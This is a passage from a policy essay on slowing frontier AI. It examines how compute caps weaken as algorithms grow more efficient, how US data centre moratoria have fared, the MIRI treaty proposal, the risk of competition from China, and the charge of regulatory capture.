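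Inspectors also can't rely on estimates from outside the companies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used for Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold. A worldwide cap at that level would still have allowed Anthropic to train those models.

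Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. The MIRI draft uses an older estimate of three times a year. The table shows how much more a developer could get from the same number of operations:

| Years after the cap begins | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
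|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 216 |
| 5 | 243 | 7,776 |

At the faster rate, a developer who obeyed a cap of 10²⁶ operations could, after two years, build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. MIRI's much lower cap also becomes less restrictive over time. A year after DeepSeek-R1's release, a developer could have matched it with about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is under MIRI's cap.

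Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but to hold capabilities steady at the faster rate, they would have to cut it from 10²⁶ operations to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 1.3 × 10²² after five. Four H100s could do a run at the five-year cap in 90 days, so by then inspectors would have to look for hardware about the size of a filing cabinet.

These figures assume that research continues at its present speed, which is unlikely under a strict treaty. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a government that limited a company's total computing power would probably slow the company's progress on algorithms too. A cap on the computing power used in each training run would slow that progress much less, because the company could still try thousands of ideas in runs below the limit.

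The MIRI draft restricts research because efficiency gains weaken a cap on computing power. If the restrictions cut those gains to 20% a year, the cap would weaken as much in ten years as it would in one year at the current pace. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

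Inspectors could miss banned AI research. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people, and AI systems now do some of the research that inspectors would ask people about. A single idea can also undo years of limits on computing power. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

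### What data centre moratoria have stopped

A ban on building data centres would limit computing power without the need to measure training runs. In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without similar protections.

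The moratorium on AI data centers proposed by Bernie Sanders and AOC would end only when Congress passed an AI safety law that expressly lifted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Companies that wanted to resume would therefore need enough votes in Congress, whereas a moratorium with an expiry date would end without a vote. The bill has not become law, and its supporters still need to get it through Congress.

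States and towns have gone further. By October 7, 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban on data centers, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other counts are lower. *Fear of AI bubble could pop the bubble*, from the investor's newsletter Interconnected, describes a dashboard whose count of active moratoria rose from 55 in April to 183 by August. The gap is partly due to the different dates, and probably also to whether each count includes permanent bans and expired pauses.

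The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in September that local moratoria were delaying 1.5 gigawatts of data center capacity, out of roughly 20 planned in places with restrictions. By October it had found three delayed projects totaling 2.3 gigawatts, out of about 21 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). That is 11% of the capacity planned in those places, and equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts expected to open nationwide in 2027. The three projects have been delayed, not cancelled. Most moratoria don't delay any project because they cover sites other than the developer's, or a permit the developer already has or won't need until the pause is over.

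mjbommar, in *Moratorium Nation*, finds that most local moratoria run for 6 to 12 months, to give officials time to write permanent rules. Many then lapse once the rules exist, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. Some last longer. Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 in November to extend its pause until June 30, 2027 (Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Developers can also sue. One is challenging Imperial County, California, on the ground that an emergency moratorium requires an immediate threat, which local opposition alone cannot prove.

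Statewide pauses could do more. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a project at a former mill (Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*). On July 14, New York became the first state to impose one (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). The order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre projects in New York were waiting for a grid connection (Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*).

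New York's threshold suits a state worried about its electricity supply. It would do little to limit AI, because the 26,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would draw only about 36 megawatts.

Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state, and its pause lasted eight weeks. On September 21 Governor Greg Abbott, who was running for re-election, told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres until other agencies had reviewed their effects on power and water. Some construction approvals got through an automated filing system anyway, and the agency suspended 17 of them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and said he would lift it right after the election.

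Gina Hinojosa won on November 3. Ten days later, Governor Greg Abbott's office told the Texas environmental agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again. The grid operator had planned to publish its findings on December 10. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that one of the first approvals was for a gas plant to power a SpaceX data centre. Abbott had imposed the pause alone, so he could decide that its exit condition had been met.

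Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data center capacity, more than half of it in Texas. Pauses are less likely to affect the 56.7 gigawatts already under construction across the country.

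Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, likewise think that the data centres due in 2027 are mostly safe, while construction has not begun on most of those due in 2028. If the new governors keep their promises, the 11% figure will soon be out of date.

### Who loses, and who can be watched

| Proposal | Who has to comply | How outsiders could detect cheating | Substitute | What they give up | Exit condition |
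|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | A few labs | No method | Existing models | Six months of larger training runs | A date |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Every developer | No method | Less powerful AI | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | Nobody yet | Governments would develop methods | Not needed yet | Nothing yet | None yet |
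| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | American developers | Federal regulator | Narrower AI | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI for a time | New rules for the pause, none for the ban |
| MIRI treaty, 2025 | Every country | Chip tracking and inspections | Existing models and specialised AI | New training above 10²⁴ operations, and much research | Years of success in alignment |
| Local moratoria | Builders in one place | Visible construction | Another county | Some tax revenue and jobs | Usually new rules |
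| National data centre bill, 2026 | American builders | Visible construction | Existing or foreign data centres | New AI data centres | A law that expressly ends it |

Local moratoria meet two of the conditions that real stops had in common. A county board gives up little that its voters value, and many people are pushing for the stop. Greenwood reports that voters chose tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided in 2026 by early November. But the board has no control over the next county, so a developer can often build there.

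The coalition might also break up if developers met its demands. A developer that pays for the power lines may satisfy people who object to higher electricity bills, but not people who fear superintelligence. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoria work only if officials use the time to gather data and bring companies and residents together. That could produce better data centres, but it would not slow AI much.

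The MIRI treaty covers everyone and has a serious plan for detecting violations, but the governments and companies that would have to accept it would lose an enormous amount. Existing models would satisfy many of today's users, but not investors who have paid for the next generation or armies that expect to need it.

Advocates reply that the leaders of these companies say they want to slow down. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes several such statements. Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew others were pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying if other countries slowed too. In September 2026 Musk, Hassabis and Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down.

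If these leaders mean it, each would prefer stopping together to winning the race, so they are not really in a prisoner's dilemma. Each mainly needs to know that the others have stopped, and good verification could be enough for that. But it is easy to promise to stop if everyone else does, and Amodei opposes a general halt. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach is better evidence of willingness to stop because the company acted alone, though it did so after a failure of its own.

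### China and the charge of capture

Opponents of a pause most often cite competition from China. MIRI's researchers agree that the United States can't stop alone, and estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They estimate that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. They also admit that their proposed treaty would give up the American lead.

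Whether a rival would cheat depends on what it thinks it could win. In the earlier example, two rivals who both stop score 3 each, and a cheater scores 1 if it is caught in time. If a cheater who wasn't caught in time won the race and scored 30, inspectors would need at least a 93% chance of catching it in time to deter cheating. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world would therefore be very hard to deter. A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders, has no reason to cheat. Most of the disagreement over the treaty is about which of these beliefs governments hold, or could come to hold.

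Responding "in time" would also be hard. Ten times as many chips can finish a run in about a tenth of the time, so a country with 260,000 H100s that openly left the treaty could complete 10²⁶ operations in nine days. MIRI's researchers acknowledge this problem. Dismantling the chips and the factories would give other countries perhaps a decade to respond, but the researchers left this out to make the treaty easier to accept. A country that left might also have nuclear weapons, which would make it very dangerous to disrupt its data centres by force.

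Other opponents allege regulatory capture, as David Sacks did about Amodei's plan for new laws. The charge has some merit against a compute cap, because companies that had already trained models above the limit could go on selling them, while newcomers could not legally train a competitor. Governments could reduce this advantage by regulating prices or making the companies license their models to others.

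The charge is a less convincing explanation of why people want a cap. Under a cap, the leading companies would also lose the products they expect to sell next, and a company trying to protect its profits would probably ask for rules that let it continue.
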